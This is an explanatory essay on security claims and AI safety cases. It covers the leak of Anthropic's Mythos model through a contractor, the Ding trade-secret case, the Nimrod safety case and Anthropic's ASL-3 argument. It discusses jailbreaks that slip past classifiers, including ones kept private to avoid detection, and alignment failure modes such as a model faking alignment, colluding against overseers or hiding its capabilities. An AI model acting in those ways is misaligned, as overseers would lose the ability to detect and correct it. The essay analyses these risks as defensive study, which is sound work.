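On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not offer it to the public. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in tests, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic shared it through Project Glasswing, which was supposed to give defenders a head start over attackers. Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined as named partners, and about 40 others received access.

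Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. The table lists that report and Anthropic's response separately, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes them.

| Question | Bloomberg's report | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
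| Did outsiders use Mythos? | Yes, regularly | It was investigating a report that they had |
| How did they get in? | With the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models | The report concerned "one of our third-party vendor environments" |
| Did they reach anything else? | Yes, other unreleased Anthropic models | It had no sign of activity beyond the supplier or of any effect on its own systems |

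The answers in the last row can both be true, because the other models may have been available in the same supplier's environment.

Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group could use the model. The evidence about what the group did with it is weaker. An unnamed source said the members had not used it for hacking. During the investigation, VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had lost access, or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities.

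Anthropic's statement about its own systems was more reassuring for customers who stored data there than for anyone worried about what strangers could do with Mythos, since strangers could use it from the supplier's environment. The Next Web describes the failure as a gap between Anthropic's controls and those of a supplier that held credentials. The hacking tests that Anthropic disclosed in July also went wrong in an outside company's environment.

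### What "restricted access" depended on

Anthropic could decide which organisations had permission to use Mythos, but whether anyone else could use it depended on how each organisation protected its logins, chose its staff and supervised its contractors. The published partner list did not cover everyone who mattered to security, because the contractor in Bloomberg's report evaluated models for Anthropic and was apparently not a Glasswing partner.

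Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security. Lindner thought that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". The number of people matters because each of them is another possible route to a leak, so the hospital's formula applies here too. If n people have access and each independently has a chance p of letting an outsider in, then

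P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that p is one in 1,000 over a year, an invented figure.

| People with access | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 86% |

A company could hire very trustworthy people and still end up in the last row. But the result also depends on p, which Lindner did not estimate. If one person in 100,000 would let an outsider in, the risk with 2,000 people would be about 2%. Good vetting and well-protected logins lower p, and giving fewer people access lowers n.

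Lindner went further and said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. The worry is reasonable, since a government has more ways to recruit or deceive a contractor than hobbyists do. But he inferred this from one leak and offered no direct evidence of Chinese access.

Attackers can enter through a supplier's software as well as through its people. In October, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described a report that AI agents had reached the company's business systems through third-party software. Even perfect vetting of contractors would not remove the risk from the software a company buys from them.

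The restriction on Mythos still had some value. Mozilla used a preview of the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and a general release would have let attackers look for the same flaws at the same time. A handful of unauthorised users is also a much smaller problem than millions. As long as the weights stay on controlled servers, the company can cut off an unauthorised account once it finds one, whereas nobody can recall a stolen copy.

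Those benefits support the claim that restriction reduced the risk, which is weaker than the claim that only approved organisations could use the model. The difference mattered in practice for Anthropic, which was suing the US Department of Defense for labelling it a supply chain risk. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's case rested partly on the argument that it applied rigorous access controls to its most capable models.

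### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software for its supercomputing data centres. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how Google protected its technical secrets. Guards and badge readers controlled access to the buildings, and staff needed two forms of identification to log in. Google logged file transfers and used both software and human analysts to look for malicious activity. It restricted its most sensitive documents to employees whose work involved them.

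Ding was one of those employees. Between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files from Google's network to a personal cloud account. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) notes that an earlier charge put the number at more than 500. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says that the evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages describing the design of Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, and a custom network card. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another.

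Google discovered the theft in two stages, according to the indictment. On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google detected the upload and questioned him. He said he had uploaded the files because he wanted a record of his work, and on December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the files from 2022 and 2023.

He resigned by email on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It then suspended his network access, locked his laptop and searched his activity history. The search revealed the earlier uploads, which had begun more than 19 months before.

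Google had therefore kept the records it needed, but for most of that time nobody recognised what they contained. As in OpenAI's case, the response to an alert was too narrow. The investigator dealt with the December upload, and Google searched more widely only after it learned about the start-up. The delay gave Ding time to download the stolen secrets to his own computer, which the Justice Department says he did less than two weeks before he resigned. If that date and the indictment's are both right, he did so after signing the statement that he no longer had them.

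An earlier search could not have undone the first uploads, since those files had been in Ding's personal account for months, but it could have revealed a much larger theft to Google while he still worked there.

This account of Google's controls comes from prosecutors, who had a reason to make the controls sound good because US law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. A court can find those measures reasonable without deciding that they would stop an employee from taking documents he could already open.

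### Spies and other insiders

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the theft convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

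Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that the judge sentenced Ding on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The ruling matters for threat models because, on the judge's reading of the evidence, Ding was an engineer who wanted to start a company. Companies that worry about insiders often picture a trained agent working for a foreign state, much as the designers of British cash machines pictured expert codebreakers. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The judge was deciding whether Ding had worked for the Chinese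 government, not how good Google's security was. Even so, the theft went unnoticed for more than a year and a half at one of the world's best-resourced technology companies.

A company might reasonably say that its defences do not cover sophisticated insiders. It would need separate evidence that they stop all other insiders, though readers could easily assume that they do. Ding's case suggests that an ordinary employee with the right permissions can also be hard to stop.

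### RAND's security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, has made the most detailed public attempt to specify who a defence should stop. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* set out five security levels for weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends that framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to run. Much of what Ding took was closer to such knowledge than to weights.

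They define five levels of protection to match five classes of attacker, and identify 44 ways an attacker could obtain a company's insights. Each level describes what an organisation would probably need to do to protect a particular insight against an attacker of a particular ability.

| Level for insights | What it involves | Burden on the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic security and good industry practice, with some separation of information from level 2 | Small |
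| 3 | Formal classification of data, a programme against insider threats, separated networks and checks on suppliers | Larger, but probably manageable for an ordinary company |
| 4 and 5 | Isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication | Likely to change how the organisation works, and may require government help |

Insider-threat programmes first appear at level 3. Yet the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human routes, such as recruiting an employee, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. A company at level 2 could therefore meet its benchmark and still be exposed to people much less capable than a foreign intelligence agency. Employees can also give away an important idea in a casual conversation or a conference talk, so some attackers would not have to steal anything.

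The framework's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people know all of it. This reduces both the number of people who could leak a given secret and the amount each could leak. It would not have kept Ding from documents he needed for his work. Google already restricted those documents by job, so a stricter system would have had to divide his work more finely or limit how many files he could copy.

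Weights are easier to protect in this respect than insights, because a company can keep them on a few central servers and control every program that reads them. Insights exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an organisation might sensibly aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. Calling it "a level 4 company" would then probably lead people to overestimate how well it protected everything else.

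The two kinds of protection also depend on each other. Strong protection for insights requires suitable protection for the weights, because someone who obtains the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. If an organisation reached level 4 in its offices but left the weights on a poorly guarded server, an attacker could steal the weights and learn some of the methods that the office security was meant to protect.

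### How an exclusion disappears

Suppose a company publishes a statement that its controls protect the model's weights against criminal groups, but not against skilled employees who already have access to them. This is an honest claim about one component, and a careful reader will know to ask about insiders next. A salesperson then tells a customer that the weights meet a recognised security standard. The customer tells a regulator that the weights are secure, and the regulator tells the public that the model cannot fall into the wrong hands.

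The claim can change at each step without anyone lying. The salesperson leaves out which attackers the standard covers, and the customer leaves out any mention of the standard. The regulator makes a bigger change by turning a claim about the weights into one about the model's abilities, although the Mythos group could reportedly use those abilities without having the weights.

People who hear only the shortened versions may mistake the risk from outsiders for the whole risk, like someone who judged the imaginary hospital's security by its cipher alone. The limits of the Wi-Fi and seL4 proofs were also easy to leave out when shortening the claims. An exclusion for insiders is even easier to leave out, because a company may find it awkward to say publicly that it does not fully trust its staff.

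An exclusion can also grow without anyone changing its wording. If a company excludes "employees with access to the weights" when there are 20 of them and later gives access to 500, the same wording excludes a much larger risk. A statement that gave the number of people with access and their employers would be harder to misread. It would also have to count suppliers' staff, whom a company might otherwise omit because it doesn't employ them.

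When people repeat a security claim, a security level keeps slightly more of its meaning than the word "secure", since people who hear "level 3" are at least more likely to ask what it means. To answer, they need to know what the company is protecting and against whom, the two blanks in RAND's conditional question.

### The costs of insider controls

Defenders of a limited claim can reply that insider controls can hinder research. At RAND's levels 4 and 5, researchers might need permission to travel, work in closed rooms and avoid discussing their projects with colleagues. Such rules would make it harder to spot mistakes, combine ideas and publish results.

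Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold each year. This figure helps to estimate both sides of the trade-off. An insider who took two years' worth of such advances to a rival could cut the rival's compute needs to one-eighth. But if secrecy slowed a company's own research by a quarter, its yearly gain would fall from about 2.8-fold to 2.2-fold. These are rough illustrations, since they assume that a company progresses at the average rate and relies entirely on its own ideas.

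The objection that controls are too burdensome is much weaker for weights than for knowledge. Researchers rarely need to take a copy of the weights out of the building, so a company can make doing so very difficult without stopping them from talking to each other. Some controls on people also impose little burden, such as the two-person rule for handling unissued bank cards. One British bank suffered heavy losses after abolishing that rule.

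Another reply is that complete protection may be impossible. Some people have to be able to use a model, maintain its servers and understand how it works, and any of them might be dishonest, careless or under pressure. This is a good reason not to demand a guarantee, but a company should still find out which insider risks it could reduce. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that useful improvements are possible at every level. For example, Google could have searched Ding's earlier activity as soon as it caught the December upload, without closing its offices to visitors or restricting anyone's research.

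Companies that publish an exclusion also deserve some credit, because a rival that says nothing about insiders may be no safer. If customers and journalists punish only the company that admits a gap, others will learn to keep quiet. A stated exclusion lets regulators and partners decide whether they can accept the risk or need to cover it in some other way. For Mythos, that could have meant asking every supplier which people could log in and how quickly the supplier would notice a stranger using one of its accounts.

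Companies that expect to need stronger protection later may have to start work on it before they are sure they will need it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend planning now for secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, because these can take years to put in place.

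## Safety cases built from separately tested parts

A company that wants to release an AI model has to combine its evidence about filters, monitors, access rules and staff into one argument that the release is safe. Engineers in other industries do this with a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. Other industries followed after their own disasters, such as the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Because detailed safety rules tended to fall behind the technology, regulators began to set goals and left operators, who knew the equipment best, to show how they met those goals.

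### Claims, arguments and evidence

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written for people who run British military aircraft, explains the method. The writer starts with a main claim, such as that an aircraft is safe for a given use in a given environment. The writer then divides it into narrower claims until tests or records can settle each one, and explains why each piece of evidence supports its claim. A safety case for the imaginary hospital might contain these three rows:

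| Supporting claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read the stored records without the key | Published attempts to break the cipher | Experts have tried for decades and failed |
| Only current staff can log in | Monthly comparison of accounts with the payroll | A former employee's account would appear as a mismatch |
| Staff open only the records they need | Review of access logs | Reviewers ask about any unexplained access |

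The main claim is that no outsider will learn a patient's diagnosis. All three rows could be true while the laboratory sends test results to the wrong person. The step from parts to whole comes when the writer moves from the rows back up to the main claim, and it needs one more premise:

> If all the supporting claims are true, the main claim is true.

Nothing in the rows supports this premise, which needs separate evidence about how people searched for hazards and who checked their list. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whose work the manual draws on, observed that writers often present a lot of evidence without stating the argument. The claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" can be true even if the list of hazards omits the worst one, and Kelly warned against making this claim and then simply pointing the reader to such a list.

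Separate arguments about parts are sometimes enough. In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each make a safety argument for what they are responsible for. The Military Aviation Authority accepts that this works, because airliners fly in a stable and well-understood setting. But military aircraft take on new tasks in new places, so the Authority wants a single argument that covers the aircraft, the people and the procedures.

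### The hot pipe and the fuel valve in the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The fire began in a lower fuselage compartment that the crew could not reach. Three design changes, made over about twenty years, had brought fuel and heat together there.

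| Approximate date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | The manufacturer fitted a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from the engines | The compartment contained a very hot pipe |
| 1979 | British Aerospace added an air-conditioning system that drew on the duct | The pipe was hot during flight as well as when the engines started |
| 1989 | British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air | Fuel could overflow through a valve just ahead of the compartment |

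Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed through this valve during refuelling. It could then run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep in through the joints to the hot pipe. On this account, the valve released excess fuel and the duct carried hot air, both as designed. The Military Aviation Authority considers it at least as likely as not that no part failed, which would make the loss similar to that of the Mars Polar Lander. The second most likely source of fuel, a leaking coupling, would have been an ordinary technical fault. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave called the loss a "pure technical failure". He was contrasting it with enemy fire, so he may not have meant that a part broke.

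The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. It contained serious factual errors about this part of the aircraft.

| In the safety case | In the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The compartment had equipment to detect and suppress fires | It had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
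| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 |

If the figure in the last row meant one leak per million hours for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required about 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night. The mismatch is smaller if the figure applied to each coupling, since an aircraft has many, but the Authority still calls the estimate far too optimistic. Mechanics and aircrew could have corrected several of these errors, but none of those at the Nimrod's home base took part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

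Each error also made the others look less important. A leak matters less if the pipe is cold in flight, a hot pipe matters less if fuel almost never leaks, and both matter less if the compartment has a fire suppression system.

The danger was listed as hazard H73. According to the inquiry's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. At meetings in 2004, BAE's managers gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading the reports. The Ministry's team later classed H73 as "Tolerable".

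Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But it had carried the permanent refuelling equipment for only about half that time, and the air force was now flying an ageing fleet harder. Much of the good record therefore came from different conditions. There had also been warnings, including a hot-air duct that burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, before the safety case was finished.

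Much of the work on the Nimrod safety case was careless or dishonest, so it is not a pure example of reasoning from parts to the whole. But honest engineers could have made the same mistake if they had divided the aircraft by system. They would have put the valve under fuel and the duct under air supply, and each would have passed its tests. Somebody had to go through the aircraft compartment by compartment to see that the two met. Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod's safety case severely but still wanted the Ministry to keep using the method, because he concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss.

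### Anthropic's argument for its ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of precautions for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was that capable, but could not rule it out. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the company's reasons for thinking the precautions were sufficient, and is structured much like a safety case.

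Anthropic's policy required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model for such weapons. The company interpreted this as requiring it to identify the most likely ways a model could help and put significant obstacles in the way. It was mainly concerned about a non-expert who needs answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Such a person would need a universal jailbreak, because a trick that worked only once would not be enough.

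| Claim | Evidence | Conditions | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim: the safeguards put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to a weapon | The four claims below | Threats that involve long, repeated use of the model | Less likely paths, and threats that need little help |
| Universal jailbreaks are hard to find | Of 339 people who got past the first of eight questions, four answered all eight | Earlier classifiers and chemical weapons only | Attackers who need one or two answers |
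| Jailbreaks make the answers worse | Lower average scores than an unguarded model on seven of the eight questions | Testers moved on once an answer passed | Attackers who keep improving an answer |
| Anthropic can find and repair jailbreaks quickly | Experience of past repairs, rewards of up to $26,000, and monitoring of forums and black markets | Often one to ten days, but weeks or months for deeper flaws | Jailbreaks that nobody reports or detects |
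| Customers exempt from the filters are trustworthy | Manual checks on each organisation's legitimacy, conduct and security | Customers with a business need for unfiltered access | A dishonest employee of an approved customer |

In the public challenge of February 2025, the four people who got answers to all eight questions each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Someone planning a weapon for months could spend that long. But the testers were skilled, and they had a grader that told them how good their answers were, which a criminal would not have. They needed at least 40 rounds of feedback for the sixth question alone. Other differences favored the tested system over the product. The deployed classifiers were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warns that there is "no guarantee" they are as robust. Anthropic also tested versions close to release, and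 its testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which it says it has remedies.

The claim that jailbreaks make answers worse has weaker support. Across the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored 4.8 points on average and the unguarded model's answers scored 7.0. The average pass mark was 4.4, so the testers mostly stopped soon after passing, as Anthropic acknowledges. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unguarded ones. Anthropic cites a separate internal study as further evidence that jailbreaks reduce a model's usefulness.

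The case is strongest where it explains how the safeguards together achieve what none could alone. Suppose a weapon takes six months to make and Anthropic closes each jailbreak ten days after it appears. The attacker then has to keep finding new jailbreaks, even if each is easy to use.

The argument depends on Anthropic noticing the jailbreak. If an attacker keeps it private, nobody claims the reward and nothing appears on a forum. Detection then depends mainly on the offline monitors, which use more powerful classifiers. If the same jailbreak also gets past them, the attacker can continue for months. Anthropic discusses private jailbreaks as a separate threat and judges them unlikely to lead to harm.

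The deployment argument also treats theft of the model's weights as unlikely, because another set of ASL-3 rules protects them. In the same month, Anthropic amended a footnote to those rules to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The deployment argument therefore relies on a protection whose limits appear in a different document.

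Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the limits of its protections. It wrote that they are weaker against people who need only a little help and against approaches to these weapons that it had not focused on, and it admitted that it might have misjudged which threats are most likely. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* adds that the measures do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or harms unrelated to these weapons. Critics can challenge these choices because Anthropic published them, whereas BAE Systems hid its open hazards from its customer.

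A disclosure in August 2026 revealed a route around the filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month period covered by the company's latest risk report. Most of the 133 million unfiltered chats probably had nothing to do with weapons. But however long red-teamers had tested the classifiers, their results could not apply to chats the classifiers never checked.

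Anthropic also wrote the standard, interpreted it and decided that the company had met it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a company can always write a safety case that convinces itself if enough depends on it. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. Outside review would help only if the reviewers did the work, unlike the Nimrod's independent adviser, who signed without reading.

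### Starting from the whole system

Habli and colleagues, who work at the University of York, propose to build the argument from the other end. They call it the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded". It weighs safety against other values, connects technical claims with social ones, and uses established safety engineering. It has four linked parts:

| Part | What the writer has to show |
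|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's freedom fall fairly on everyone affected |
| System | The whole system, including its users, is safe enough throughout its life, both inside and outside its intended conditions |
| Model built for one purpose | The model meets the safety requirements that come from the system argument |
| General-purpose model | Its dangerous capabilities do not lead to unacceptable outcomes |

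Engineers working this way start with a possible harm and derive from it what each part must do. One example is a satellite that uses AI to detect wildfires. If the system misses a fire, firefighters arrive late, so the engineers require it to raise the alarm within three hours and locate the fire within 200 metres. If it reports a fire that does not exist, crews may be in the wrong place when a real one starts, so the engineers also limit false alarms to the rate of an existing service, about 52 a month. Somebody can then check the reason for the model's accuracy target.

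The method can also change how a model learns. Researchers had trained a model to recommend drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of one drug can harm a patient. The model recommended such changes in 35% of cases, while doctors had made them in 3%. The researchers then changed the training objective to account for this danger, which reduced the model's rate to 8%. That is still nearly three times the doctors' rate, so a system argument would have to explain why the difference is acceptable or who would catch the bad recommendations.

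Written procedures can also differ from practice. The rules in an intensive care unit may require a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may tell the nurse to give it immediately and then write the prescription once the patient has been treated. An AI system that insisted on the prescription would follow the rules and delay urgent treatment. The Nimrod's safety case contained a similar mistake because it described a pipe as hot only while the engines started.

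Habli and colleagues agree with Leveson that safety depends on context, but they do not want developers to wait until they know every use. They want developers first to rule out, with high confidence, behaviour that would be worrying in any context, such as a model hiding what it can do during tests. Developers would then assess the safety of each use once somebody has defined it. Anthropic's ASL-3 argument would fill part of one branch of such a safety case. A hospital that used Claude to suggest drug doses would also need the other branches, because a filter for weapons questions does not prevent a wrong dose.

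The BIG argument is still mostly a template, and its general-purpose branch is the least developed part. Habli and colleagues call for case studies on real systems. They also acknowledge, citing Leveson among other critics, that organisations adopt safety cases because the method seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

### Alignment methods that fail together

A developer who claims defence in depth has to show that the layers will not all fail for the same reason. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. For each, they asked whether it would have a real chance of failing under seven conditions:

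- developers are unwilling to accept the method's cost
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims
- AI systems work together against their overseers
- training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave widely
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
- a model draws dangerous lessons from its alignment training

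The table counts the conditions under which they expect each method to fail.

| Method | How it is meant to work | Fails | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | A model rates the answers, using principles that people wrote | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 0 |
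| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust the model's internal patterns for traits such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, and the results train a stronger model | 2 | 0 |

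The overlaps matter more than the totals. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and easy to combine, so a developer might well present them as three layers. Dung and Mai also see promise in combining debate with representation engineering. Their ratings imply the following numbers of working layers under each condition:

| Condition | The three cheap methods | Debate and representation engineering |
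|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness to accept costs | 3 | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Extreme or sudden progress | 0 | 1 |
| Early pretence | 0 | 1 |
| Collusion | 1 | 1 |
| Misbehaviour spreading from narrow training | 0 | 1 |
| Answers that are hard to judge | 0 | 1 |
| Dangerous lessons from training | 0 | 0 |

Under five of the seven conditions, the three cheap methods would provide no protection. The other pair does much better, since only one condition defeats both of its methods. But under most of the other conditions only one of the two would work, so the pair provides little defence in depth.

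Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. As a hypothetical example, suppose a condition that occurs 10% of the time always defeats the existing method, which otherwise fails 1% of the time. If developers add a second method just like it, both methods fail together slightly more than 10% of the time. If they instead add a method that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail together only about 3.3% of the time.

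Dung and Mai based the ratings on reasoning about the methods, not on experiments, and call them exploratory. Some are inconsistent. For example, they rate iterated amplification in their table as not prone to early pretence or collusion, but warn in the text that it may be prone to both. Two methods can share a weakness and still fail on different occasions, so the shared conditions do not measure how often the methods would fail together. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and safety testing, which they think could be valuable layers because both work so differently from training.

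Even so, a safety reviewer can use their approach to ask which conditions could defeat each layer and which layer would still work. A developer who claims three layers should be able to answer. For Anthropic's safeguards, one such condition would be an attacker keeping a jailbreak private.

### Whether a whole-system argument can be finished

Critics can object that whole-system arguments have no natural boundary. Haddon-Cave traced the loss of Nimrod XV230 to spending cuts that followed a 1998 defence review, and found that the aircraft would probably have left service before the accident if its replacement had not been late. An aircraft's safety case can hardly cover the whole defence budget, and the boundary is even less obvious for a chatbot that people use for almost everything. A developer might reasonably prefer a narrow argument that somebody can finish and check.

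A whole-system argument can start from the worst losses and trace their causes, so it does not have to describe everything. This keeps the effort in proportion to the severity of the hazards. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases were far too long and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. A short account of everything that could start a fire in one compartment would have been more useful to the Nimrod's crew than most of the paperwork.

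The intended use also limits what a safety case covers. Kelly argued that nobody can show a system to be safe without saying what it is for. Stating the use also lets people see which claims to recheck when it changes. General-purpose models make this harder, because their developers cannot foresee every use. Habli and colleagues divide the work between the developer, who argues about capabilities that are dangerous in any setting, and organizations such as hospitals and banks, which each argue about their own system. These arguments then have to fit together, so each hospital or bank needs to know exactly what the developer has promised.

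Supporters of safety cases accept that the work never ends, and Habli and colleagues want people to keep revising the argument as the system and its surroundings change. An unfinished case can still be useful if readers know what is missing. The hazards left open in the Nimrod safety case could have served as a list of urgent jobs, but people signed off the work as though it were complete.

The objection still has some force, because a company cannot know how many dangers nobody has thought of, and one in a hurry can stop looking whenever it likes. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid, who later worked on the BIG argument, suggested that writers of safety cases argue only that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and list what still needed fixing. Haddon-Cave agreed and recommended renaming the documents "risk cases". The Military Aviation Authority repeats many of his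 criticisms in its manual but has kept the old name.
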